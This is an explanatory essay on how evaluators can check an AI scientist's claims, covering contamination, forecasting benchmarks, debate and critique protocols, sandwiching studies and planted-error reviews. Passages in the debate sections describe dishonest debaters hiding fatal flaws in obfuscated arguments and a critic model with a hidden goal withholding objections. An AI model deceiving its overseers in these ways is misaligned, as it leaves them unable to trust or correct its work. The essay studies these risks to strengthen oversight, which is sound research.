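One of Kosmos's more ambitious claims shows what new data can add. Kosmos proposed that certain neurons become vulnerable with age because they lose enzymes called flippases. These enzymes keep a particular fat on the inner side of the cell's membrane. When the fat appears on the outer side, the brain's immune cells treat it as a signal to eat the cell.

The developers first tested the claim on mouse data from another laboratory and found the same pattern, though with a smaller effect. They then had an AI agent test the claim repeatedly on the original data. Those runs also supported it, but any flaw in that data would have affected all of them. Data from people in an early stage of Alzheimer's disease showed a comparable trend. Because the three data sets agree, the pattern is much less likely to be an accident of one of them. But all three measure gene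 activity, so none shows that the fat reached the outside of the membrane, or that immune cells removed the neurons for that reason. To test that, someone could restore the enzymes in ageing mice and count the surviving neurons.

An independent laboratory that repeats an experiment can catch contaminated samples, faulty instruments and invented data. But it can miss an error in the method that both laboratories share, which is a risk if the AI scientist wrote the instructions for both. A failure to reproduce the result is also ambiguous, since the second laboratory may lack a skill that the instructions require but do not mention.

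An experiment can distinguish between two theories only if they predict different results. King describes how the robot scientist Adam chose experiments to distinguish among its competing hypotheses, and the hospital group could do the same. If the standard theory holds that infections trigger flares, both theories predict flares after an infection, so observing them doesn't favor either theory. Only the bacterial theory predicts that patients who lack the bacterium will rarely flare after an infection.

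### Contamination and prediction

A system may also pass a test because the answer was in its training data, which is known as contamination. The test then measures memory instead of discovery. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, adds that a system with web access can find the answer during the test. Restricting web access and choosing papers published after the model was trained both help, but details of a paper may have appeared earlier in forum posts, lecture slides or transcripts of talks. The answer may also come from private files, as the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery showed.

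Abram points out that contamination also weakens tests in which a system must reproduce a published result. A system that knows the conclusion can write a convincing series of steps towards it without deriving anything. Such tests can also penalise good work, because a system that gets the right answer fails if the published paper got it wrong.

The best protection against memorised answers is to ask for a prediction before anyone has published the result. CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has worked this way since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories will soon work out, or have just worked out but not released. Teams receive only the sequence of each protein's building blocks and submit a predicted structure by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold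 2 predicted many of the structures, which it could not have memorised, about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

The hospital group's stored blood samples offer similar protection as long as the patients' outcomes have never left the hospital. A stronger test would be to have the model predict which current patients will flare in the next three months, give the predictions to someone outside the project, and check them when the three months are over.

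Successful predictions don't prove that an explanation is right. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested AI systems in simulated worlds with an altered law of physics. When drag was altered, the systems often predicted motion successfully while relying on the wrong mechanism. When gravity was altered, they often identified the right mechanism but could not produce stable predictions. The paper gives no firm estimate of how common this is because some planned runs were unfinished. The hospital group could have the same problem if the bacterium merely thrives in patients who are about to flare. The theory would then predict flares well, but removing the bacterium would not prevent them.

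### Whether a model's forecast can replace the experiment

Experiments are expensive, so it would help if a language model could forecast their results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting 405 findings in physics, chemistry and biology. The findings came from papers published after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data, and the models had no web access.

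The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human specialists about 20%. The specialists were much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how they rated feasibility or their own confidence.

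The study tested models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer ones may do better. It also suggests a way to use a model that can't judge its own reliability. The models were more accurate on questions that human specialists had rated as feasible to predict, so the hospital group could ask its specialists for those ratings and rely on the model's forecasts only where the ratings are high. But these are often the experiments the group has least need to run, because its specialists can already predict the results.

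### Five experiments for 500 candidates

Suppose the model proposes 500 possible causes of the flares, of which 10 are real, and the group can test only five in the laboratory. Assume that laboratory tests are always correct. If the group picks five at random, it will find 0.1 real causes on average (5 × 10/500) and has about a 10% chance of finding at least one.

The easier checks can serve as a screen. If they pass 80% of the real causes and 5% of the false ones, 8 real and about 24.5 false candidates remain. Five random picks will then include 1.2 real causes on average, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 78%. But if the model's false candidates are persuasive enough that 30% of them pass, 147 remain with the 8 real ones. The average then falls to 0.3, and the chance of finding at least one falls to about 24%.

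With the good screen, the group would gain more by rejecting more false candidates than by keeping the real causes it now loses. If the screen passed every real cause, the average would rise only from 1.2 to 1.4, whereas halving the false-pass rate to 2.5% would raise it to 2.0. So it is worth having a specialist spend an afternoon checking a candidate before it takes up one of the five laboratory tests, even if the specialist occasionally rejects a real cause.

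The group will not know which screen it has, and five tests give only a rough idea. All five would fail about 22% of the time with the good screen and about 76% of the time with the bad one. Five failures should make the group more suspicious of its screen, but they could easily happen by chance with the good one.

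## Using AI critics and debate to help a weaker judge

The hospital group could ask other AI systems to help its specialists judge the bacterial theory. Suppose the theory depends on the claim that the bacterium causes patients who carry it to flare more often after an infection, and the model supports this claim with the records of 400 patients. If the group only asks the model to justify the claim, it is using consultancy, in which one AI system defends its answer to the judge with no opposing system. Researchers treat consultancy as the baseline that other procedures should outperform.

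### Three procedures applied to one claim

In a critique, the group gives the claim, the records and the code to a second AI system and asks it for the most serious flaw it can find. This critic replies that doctors gave steroids to the sickest patients and that steroids help the bacterium to grow, so severe illness could explain both the bacterium and the flares. A specialist who might never have thought of steroids herself can check this objection in an hour by looking up how many carriers were taking them.

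A debate starts the same way, but the proposer, the system that made the claim, can reply. Here it replies that carriers flare more often even among patients who never took steroids. The opponent answers that this comparison covers only 30 patients and that the program counted six of them twice. The proposer denies the double counting, so the specialist compares six pairs of record numbers and decides the debate on what she finds. She judges one narrow question instead of the whole analysis. When developers train systems through debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

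Decomposition splits the claim into questions that different people can answer separately:

1. Did the laboratory test detect the bacterium correctly?
2. Did staff take each sample before the flare began?
3. Were carriers and non-carriers equally ill at the start?
4. Did the program calculate the two flare rates correctly?
5. If all four answers are yes, does it follow that the bacterium caused the extra flares?

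*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls this approach factored cognition, in which a person divides a hard task into subtasks that people can each solve in a manageable time. Here a microbiologist, a nurse, a doctor and a statistician could each take one question. But splitting the claim hasn't made the fifth question any easier, and somebody still has to think of other causes, such as a diet that favours both the bacterium and the flares.

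Splitting also creates more chances to make a mistake. If five people each answer correctly 95% of the time, independently, and the group accepts a claim only when all five approve, it accepts a true claim about 77% of the time. With 20 people, that falls to about 36%. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves limits on how often a person who reviews one model's claim through a series of small checks will accept a false claim or reject a true one. The proof requires a known chance that each check will expose a false claim. If a timetable has 100 requirements, checking one at random will expose a faulty timetable at least 1% of the time. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a question like whether two groups of patients were equally ill. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges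 flagged some invalid arguments, but their answers varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### What debate can do in theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which yes-or-no questions this judge could settle with different kinds of help.

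A judge who sees a single answer with its supporting evidence can settle problems in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough for the judge to check. For example, asking whether a large number has a factor below some limit is an NP problem, because the factor itself is the proof.

With debate, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the questions a computer can answer using memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A full proof would list a winning reply to every possible sequence of moves, which would be too long for anyone to read. But a novice can learn the answer by watching two perfect players play one game and seeing who wins. Most computer scientists believe that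 PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

The formal argument builds up a debate one exchange at a time. With a single piece of evidence *x* about a question *q*, the judge *H* can settle whether there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) holds. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the judge can settle whether there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds for every *y*. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every", and when the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE.

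Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A dishonest debater who claims 78,500 must also say how many of them lie below 500,000, and so must give a wrong count for at least one half of the range. The opponent points to that half, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts and test whether that number is prime. For numbers of up to 300 digits, the debate would take only about 1,000 rounds.

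But the opponent in that longer debate must know which half is wrong, and no computer could count so many primes. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes. It also relies on several other assumptions:

- The judge always decides the final question correctly.
- The debaters compete and do not collude.
- Each step has a definite right answer. In a simulation with random noise, a dishonest debater could choose noise that makes every step plausible and the outcome wildly improbable.
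- The judge can confirm any evidence that a debater reveals.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and treat debate's underlying idea, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", as something to test. In a small experiment, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. With debate, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, or 74.4% if the dishonest side did not have to name its digit at the start. The debaters could reveal misleading pixels but could not fake any. The hospital group has the same protection only if its specialists can look up whatever a debater cites.

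### Flaws that nobody can find

In tests with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, according to BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a recording of a 2020 post by the researcher Beth Barnes. Researchers call this weakness of debate the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain it with another example about primes. A quick test can show that the product of two very large primes isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but neither knows which. If only one is false, the opponent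 has a one-in-ten chance of guessing it. The debater then splits the range the opponent picks into ten more, and after six rounds the opponent's chance of having followed the error every time is one in a million.

Something similar could happen in the hospital. The model might use 300 small statistical adjustments to argue that severe illness does not explain the flares. If the opponent has seen the pattern disappear in another hospital's data, it has good evidence that an adjustment is wrong, but it may be unable to identify which one. A judge who decides against any opponent that cannot name the flaw will accept the false claim. Distrusting every long argument would not solve this, because many true results need long arguments.

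*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced a method that lets an honest debater win with a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even if the argument is short in the form that an AI system uses.

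### Asking for probabilities instead of a flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover gets a larger reward the further the estimate was from the truth, but only if it named the right direction.

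The estimator therefore never has to locate the error. In the example with ten ranges, it can give each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably pick an empty range, where the estimate was off by only 10 percentage points. The estimator would then give each of the next ten ranges a 1% chance. The prover gains little from these small errors, and the estimator can still maintain that the original claim is false.

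The method rewards honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong when each of its parts has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Then *ρ* is 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. For an argument that depends on every one of its 100 steps, *ρ* is 100.

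The protocol has two proven guarantees. First, an honest prover that can answer every part of a stable argument receives at least a fixed average reward, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only a limited amount of extra computation and keeps the prover's average reward to about that fixed amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is right 80% of the time would therefore receive at most about 80% of the fixed amount. The limit on dishonest provers still holds when an argument is unstable, but an honest prover can then lose even though its claim is true.

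These guarantees hold only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular theory. The bound on the estimator's compute grows as 8 to the power of the number of parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but constructs it with a procedure that needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

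### Choosing which part to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later gave a simpler method with stronger guarantees. The proposer splits its claim into parts and says whether each is true. The opponent then calculates how easily errors in the parts could overturn the conclusion. If the argument is too sensitive to such errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, with higher odds for the parts that matter more, and the process repeats until a person judges the last part.

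Suppose the proposer argues that a statistical assumption is sound because 66 of 99 papers support it. If most of the 99 papers don't support it, the proposer must have miscited at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random then has at least a one in four chance of finding a miscited paper, even without knowing which ones they are. But if the proposer claims the support of only 50 papers, a single error would remove the majority, and the chance of finding it with a random pick could be as low as 1 in 50.

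Li and colleagues prove that an honest proposer always wins if it can answer every part and its argument is stable enough. They also prove that an opponent following the rules catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ*, where *d* is the number of rounds. This holds for each individual claim, not just on average, and neither side can do better than by following the rules honestly. With *ρ* equal to 4 and three rounds, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each round splits a claim into 99 parts, that is far fewer than the almost one million final questions there would be to check. With *ρ* equal to 50, the same confidence would take about 374,000 repetitions.

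They also show that no method can use substantially fewer human judgements on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected. Checking delicate arguments will therefore still take many human judgements unless researchers find a way around that restriction.

In the hospital's theory, the bacterium makes a fat, the fat sensitises the cells, and an infection activates them. Every link in this chain has to hold, so *ρ* equals the number of links, which is manageable for three or four links but not for a long chain. The group can ask for several independent lines of evidence for each link, so that one bad study does not break it. Mathematical proofs usually need every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for those and saving their debates for less exact claims. Even in the easy case, checking forty theories a week with 190 human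 judgements each would take 7,600 judgements a week, more than any hospital could manage.

Both methods also assume the person's verdict on the final question is correct. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how a system learns from debates when the judge is sometimes wrong. They found that on some problems the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge is wrong *k* times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels need not add many more than *k* mistakes. If the immunologist and her colleagues share a wrong belief about immune cells, a system that learns from their verdicts may make errors well beyond the debates they misjudged.

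### Five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on tasks with known answers: 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which a system must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting separately as critic, accepted or rejected the answer and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge saw only the proposer's answer and argument. Unlike most sandwiching experiments, the study used no human judges.

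The researchers measured performance with macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts all 100 is correct 70% of the time but useless. The F1 score for wrong answers is 2*c*/(2*c* + *f* + *m*), where *c* is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, *f* is the number of right answers it also rejects, and *m* is the number of wrong answers it misses. This judge rejects nothing, so it scores 0 for wrong answers. The equivalent formula for right answers gives 82%, and its macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 41%. A judge that accepts 63 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 76%, although its accuracy is only 11 points higher. A gain in macro-F1 can therefore be much larger than the gain in accuracy.

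| Stronger model and judge | Tasks | Gain of debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Correct verdicts for which the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
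| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Debate thus helped three pairs by 7 to 16 points and had no measurable effect on the other two. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic.

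Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether a judge would benefit if only one held. The models that gained were also the most capable in the study, which may explain some of the difference. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis, and five pairs are too few to confirm it.

For the pairs that gained, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how many right answers it rejected. If debate lowered the hospital group's false-pass rate from 30% to 20%, and half of the model's claims were true, the share of accepted claims that are true would rise from 75% to 82%. If only 5% of the model's claims were true, that share would rise from 14% to 19%, so most accepted claims would still be false.

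Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later exchanges, the judges in those three pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant still gave worse results than debate, so the gain there probably came from having a critic and not just from more computing. An evaluator who needs one verdict on one result can therefore get most of the benefit of a full debate from a single critique, with less computing, at least for this kind of task. The study did not train any models on the verdicts, and longer debates might still be useful in training.

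The debates also revealed problems in another coding benchmark, where some tests did not match the task descriptions. Evaluators could use critics in the same way to look for mistakes in their own answer keys.

### Why earlier experiments disagreed

Elasky and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier debate experiments. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the judge answered questions about a passage it could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from debaters quoting the relevant lines. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, and found that debate helped little or not at all when the judge had all the information.

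The choice of baseline may have mattered too. In some earlier experiments, researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which made consultancy look worse than it would if the system argued for the answer it considered best. Elasky's team avoided this by letting both the proposer and the critic choose their positions.

When an AI scientist has read far more than its evaluators, their situation is partly like the one with the hidden passage. The hospital's immunologist could read any paper a critic cited, but she might never have found it among thousands. We might expect critics to help her more with that kind of problem than with a calculation she already has.

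### When the critic is weaker or a copy

Debate needs two sides of roughly equal ability, because a much stronger proposer could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Elasky and colleagues note that in Engels's study of weaker overseers, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at the same gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the system under oversight grew stronger. Engels's figures for debate and hidden flaws are for a gap of 400 Elo points, where the weaker player's expected score in a direct contest is about 9%. At a gap of 800 points, it falls to about 1%.

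Using a copy of the AI scientist as its critic would remove the gap in ability between them, but the copy has the same training and may accept the same false assumption about the disease. If the original has a hidden goal, the copy could have it too and might withhold its best objections. Training the two to compete gives the critic a reason to raise objections, but it still can't point out a flaw it doesn't notice.

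The closest evidence on such blind spots comes from the experiment on code and logic, where the critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, not invented objections. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to an objection that checks out than to a report that the critic found nothing wrong. In the three pairs that gained, judges who heard the critic scored within three points of it on macro-F1, so they improved only to about its level. A critic from another developer, with different training data, might miss different errors, although nobody in these studies measured how different. The same problem affects any attempt to combine several AI judgements.

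### What is known about open-ended research

None of these experiments involved open-ended research. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might expose a hidden causal assumption in a scientific proposal, or point out another factor that could explain an experiment's result, but they did not test this. The theory can't replace the missing evidence, because it assumes that every dispute ends in a question the judge can answer.

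A critic could probably have caught some of the errors in earlier tests of AI scientists. When Kosmos ruled out one way of making nucleotides, a critic could have objected that the data recorded amounts and not rates, and a biologist could have confirmed this quickly. When an agent tried a few signals and declared that none would work, a critic could have objected that a few failures do not prove a general rule. In both cases the evidence was already available, and the critic would only have had to point to it.

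Debate may not resolve whether the bacterium causes flares. The proposer may say that the bacterium comes first, and the opponent that an early, silent stage of the disease lets the bacterium grow. If the records fit both accounts, neither side can produce a fact that settles the matter, and the more persuasive system may win.

Unfamiliar concepts make a debate harder to judge. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. If the opponent must name the first error, it cannot keep moving to new ones, and the judge may be able to check that single logical step without knowing what its terms mean. Irving and colleagues say they don't know whether people can do this reliably. Scientific explanations are even harder to check, because many of their steps depend on judgement rather than logic.

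One proposal is to reward debaters for admitting that they do not know, provided they can defend the admission against an opponent. The hospital group could adopt this by allowing a debate to end without a winner, then asking both systems to name the cheapest test for which their accounts predict different results. Here, that might be testing stored samples taken a year before the patients' first symptoms. If the bacterium is already common in those samples, the opponent's account would need a much earlier silent stage. If it is absent, that would be evidence against the proposer's account.

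## Measuring how often the evaluators are fooled

After a year of reviews and debates, the hospital group might have accepted 50 of its model's claims and rejected 500. The group can't calculate its false-pass rate from these totals, because nobody knows how many of the 50 are false. To estimate the rate, the group has to run its evaluation on work with known faults and count how many it misses.

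The sample must include sound work too, since a reviewer who rejects everything never misses an error. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three language models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors, and one model answered yes for almost every article.

The group also has to set its review standard before it starts counting. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes that AI systems wrote after listening to medical consultations. Reviewers flagged 28% of the notes under one standard and 97% of the same notes under another. A false-pass rate therefore applies only to the reviewers, tools, time limits and definition of error used to measure it.

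### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Sandwiching experiments, in which non-experts supervise a model, use questions with known answers. In the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, one task used exam questions, many of which required specialist knowledge. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading a story. Participants answered 100 questions alone and another 100 with a chatbot they could question freely.

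| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

These averages come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five, but excluded one from each group who did better alone than the chatbot did, because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, feedback that evaluators of new science never get.

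The participants' confidence poorly predicted their errors. When the researchers combined the four people's answers, giving more weight to confident ones, the combined answer often had the maximum confidence of 99%. These maximum-confidence answers were wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% of the time on the stories.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answers to the rest. With this strategy, a person and a chatbot together can outscore either one alone, even if the person never notices a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning. The advantage disappears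 once the model can correctly answer every question its evaluators can.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot's initial answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. After questioning it, they scored 71%, slightly worse than the 75% they would have got by always accepting its initial answer.

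The overall score hides how often participants were fooled. Each of the 192 participants faced one wrong initial answer from the chatbot, and only 72 ended up with the right answer. That implies a false-pass rate of about 62% if undecided answers count as passes. In 20 of the 72 successes, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

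More time and web access did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those with suggestions got 73% right, those without got 74%, and GPT-4 alone got 75%. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The participants were not specialists and the models date from 2023, so the percentages will not apply to the hospital.

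### Trusting the machine's answer

These results are consistent with automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Evaluators of a superhuman scientist will normally be in that position.

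The hospital group may still have reason to keep checking, because accepting every answer would mean a false-pass rate of 100%. If a false claim could injure patients, the group may prefer a procedure that catches more of the false claims, even if its overall accuracy is lower.

It may also help if evaluators try a question before they see the model's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which teams did worse if the AI showed its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem. The group's immunologist could therefore write down what she expects the patients' records to show before she reads the model's account. This won't help much when she has no expectation of her own.

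### Planting errors in papers

Researchers have tested how well human reviewers catch errors by giving them papers with flaws planted on purpose. Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials. A journal asked 607 of its reviewers to take part, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, so on average they missed about two thirds or more.

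Reviewers may be no better at finding errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which they identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. Training has not clearly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four experiments with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely.

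AI systems have improved quickly at this task. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early test in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the errors in his first set, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting information. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 of the 100, and the worst caught 30.

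Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, which readers need to rule out selective reporting.

GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right. The hospital's specialists would have to check them all and might start skipping some.

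In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and also had the systems review clean copies. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could spot an altered number by remembering the original. The errors ranged from subtle ones, such as a wrong sign on a minor term, to blatant ones, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

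The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning, and most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. With a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, scored highest in astrophysics. It always retrieves the papers that a manuscript cites, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in that field, while no other system caught more than 27%.

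These scores look much better than the BMJ reviewers', but the papers and errors were different, so the comparison doesn't show that AI reviewers outperform people. Zubeldia and colleagues also planted only objective errors that a reviewer could point to. A theory of a disease can also be wrong because the scientist misinterpreted sound data. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that reliably caught technical problems in student projects but missed problems of interpretation and context.

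### How much a perfect score proves

Suppose the hospital group plants 30 errors and its reviewers catch them all. If they normally miss 10% of such errors, they would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). At 95% confidence, catching all 30 rules out only miss rates above about 10%. In general, if reviewers miss none of *n* errors, the upper limit on their miss rate is about 3/*n*.

If the reviewers miss 6 of the 30 errors, the best estimate of their miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 39%. This test could not establish whether they miss one error in twelve or more than one in three.

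When few of its model's claims were true, the group needed a false-pass rate of about 0.5%. To demonstrate that rate, the reviewers would have to catch about 600 planted errors without missing any, and few hospitals would have the resources for such a test. A more realistic approach would be to accept that review has a higher false-pass rate, and to test the claims that pass in the laboratory before acting on them.

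These calculations assume that the errors are independent, but a reviewer who doesn't know a statistical method may miss every error that involves it, and a tired one may miss most of the errors in a paper. The group therefore learns less from thirty errors in three papers than from thirty errors in thirty papers. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers, not single errors, when they calculate their margins of uncertainty.

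The share of errors missed may also differ from the share of wrong papers accepted. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching each of nine independent errors in a paper, she will catch at least one 96% of the time (1 − 0.7⁹), which may be enough for her to reject it. But if the paper has a single fatal error, she will miss it 70% of the time. The group should therefore plant one fatal error in each of many otherwise sound papers, and count a success only if the reviewer rejects the paper because of that error.

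Reviewers who know about the test may search harder than usual, so the group could mix the altered reports with its ordinary work. Someone outside the project could keep a sealed list of the errors and remove them before anyone acted on the reports.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The group can also estimate how many errors remain in real work by comparing the errors that two reviewers find separately. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains how two inspectors can use it to count defects.

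Suppose the immunologist finds 20 errors in a report, the statistician finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The immunologist caught 10 of the statistician's 15, or two thirds. If she catches two thirds of all the errors, the report has 30 in total. Together they have found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unseen. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If only 8 errors were on both lists, the estimated total would be 37.5, with about 10 unseen.

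The method assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other has found it. Shared blind spots violate this assumption and make the estimate too low. If the report contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 5, but the true number would be 25. If the reviewers look for different things, as a statistician and an immunologist might, their lists overlap less and the estimate comes out too high.

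Litvak's test shows that even a large panel can share blind spots. His eleven system configurations found different errors, and pooling their findings helped a great deal, but none found any of the seven omissions. Litvak could identify those omissions from his list of planted errors, but not by comparing what the configurations found.

### When the errors are the system's own

Even a large, careful test with planted errors may give the wrong false-pass rate if those errors differ from the model's own. Suppose the group's reviewers catch 95% of ordinary mistakes, such as miscalculations, but only 20% of mistakes that need an unfamiliar idea to recognise. If 90% of the planted errors are ordinary, the reviewers will catch 87.5% of them overall, and the group will estimate a false-pass rate of 12.5%. But if only 20% of the model's own errors are ordinary, the reviewers will catch 35% of them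 overall, and the real false-pass rate will be 65%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss, which is a reason to expect this kind of difference. Litvak acknowledges that the errors he inserted may not resemble natural ones, and that he spread them across categories without knowing how common each kind is in real papers.

Papers withdrawn by their authors provide errors that occurred naturally. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) assembled 1,225 cases in which the authors had named the problem. But *FLAWS* (2025) warns that such papers may contain other errors that the withdrawal notice doesn't mention. The known errors are also mostly human errors that somebody eventually noticed.

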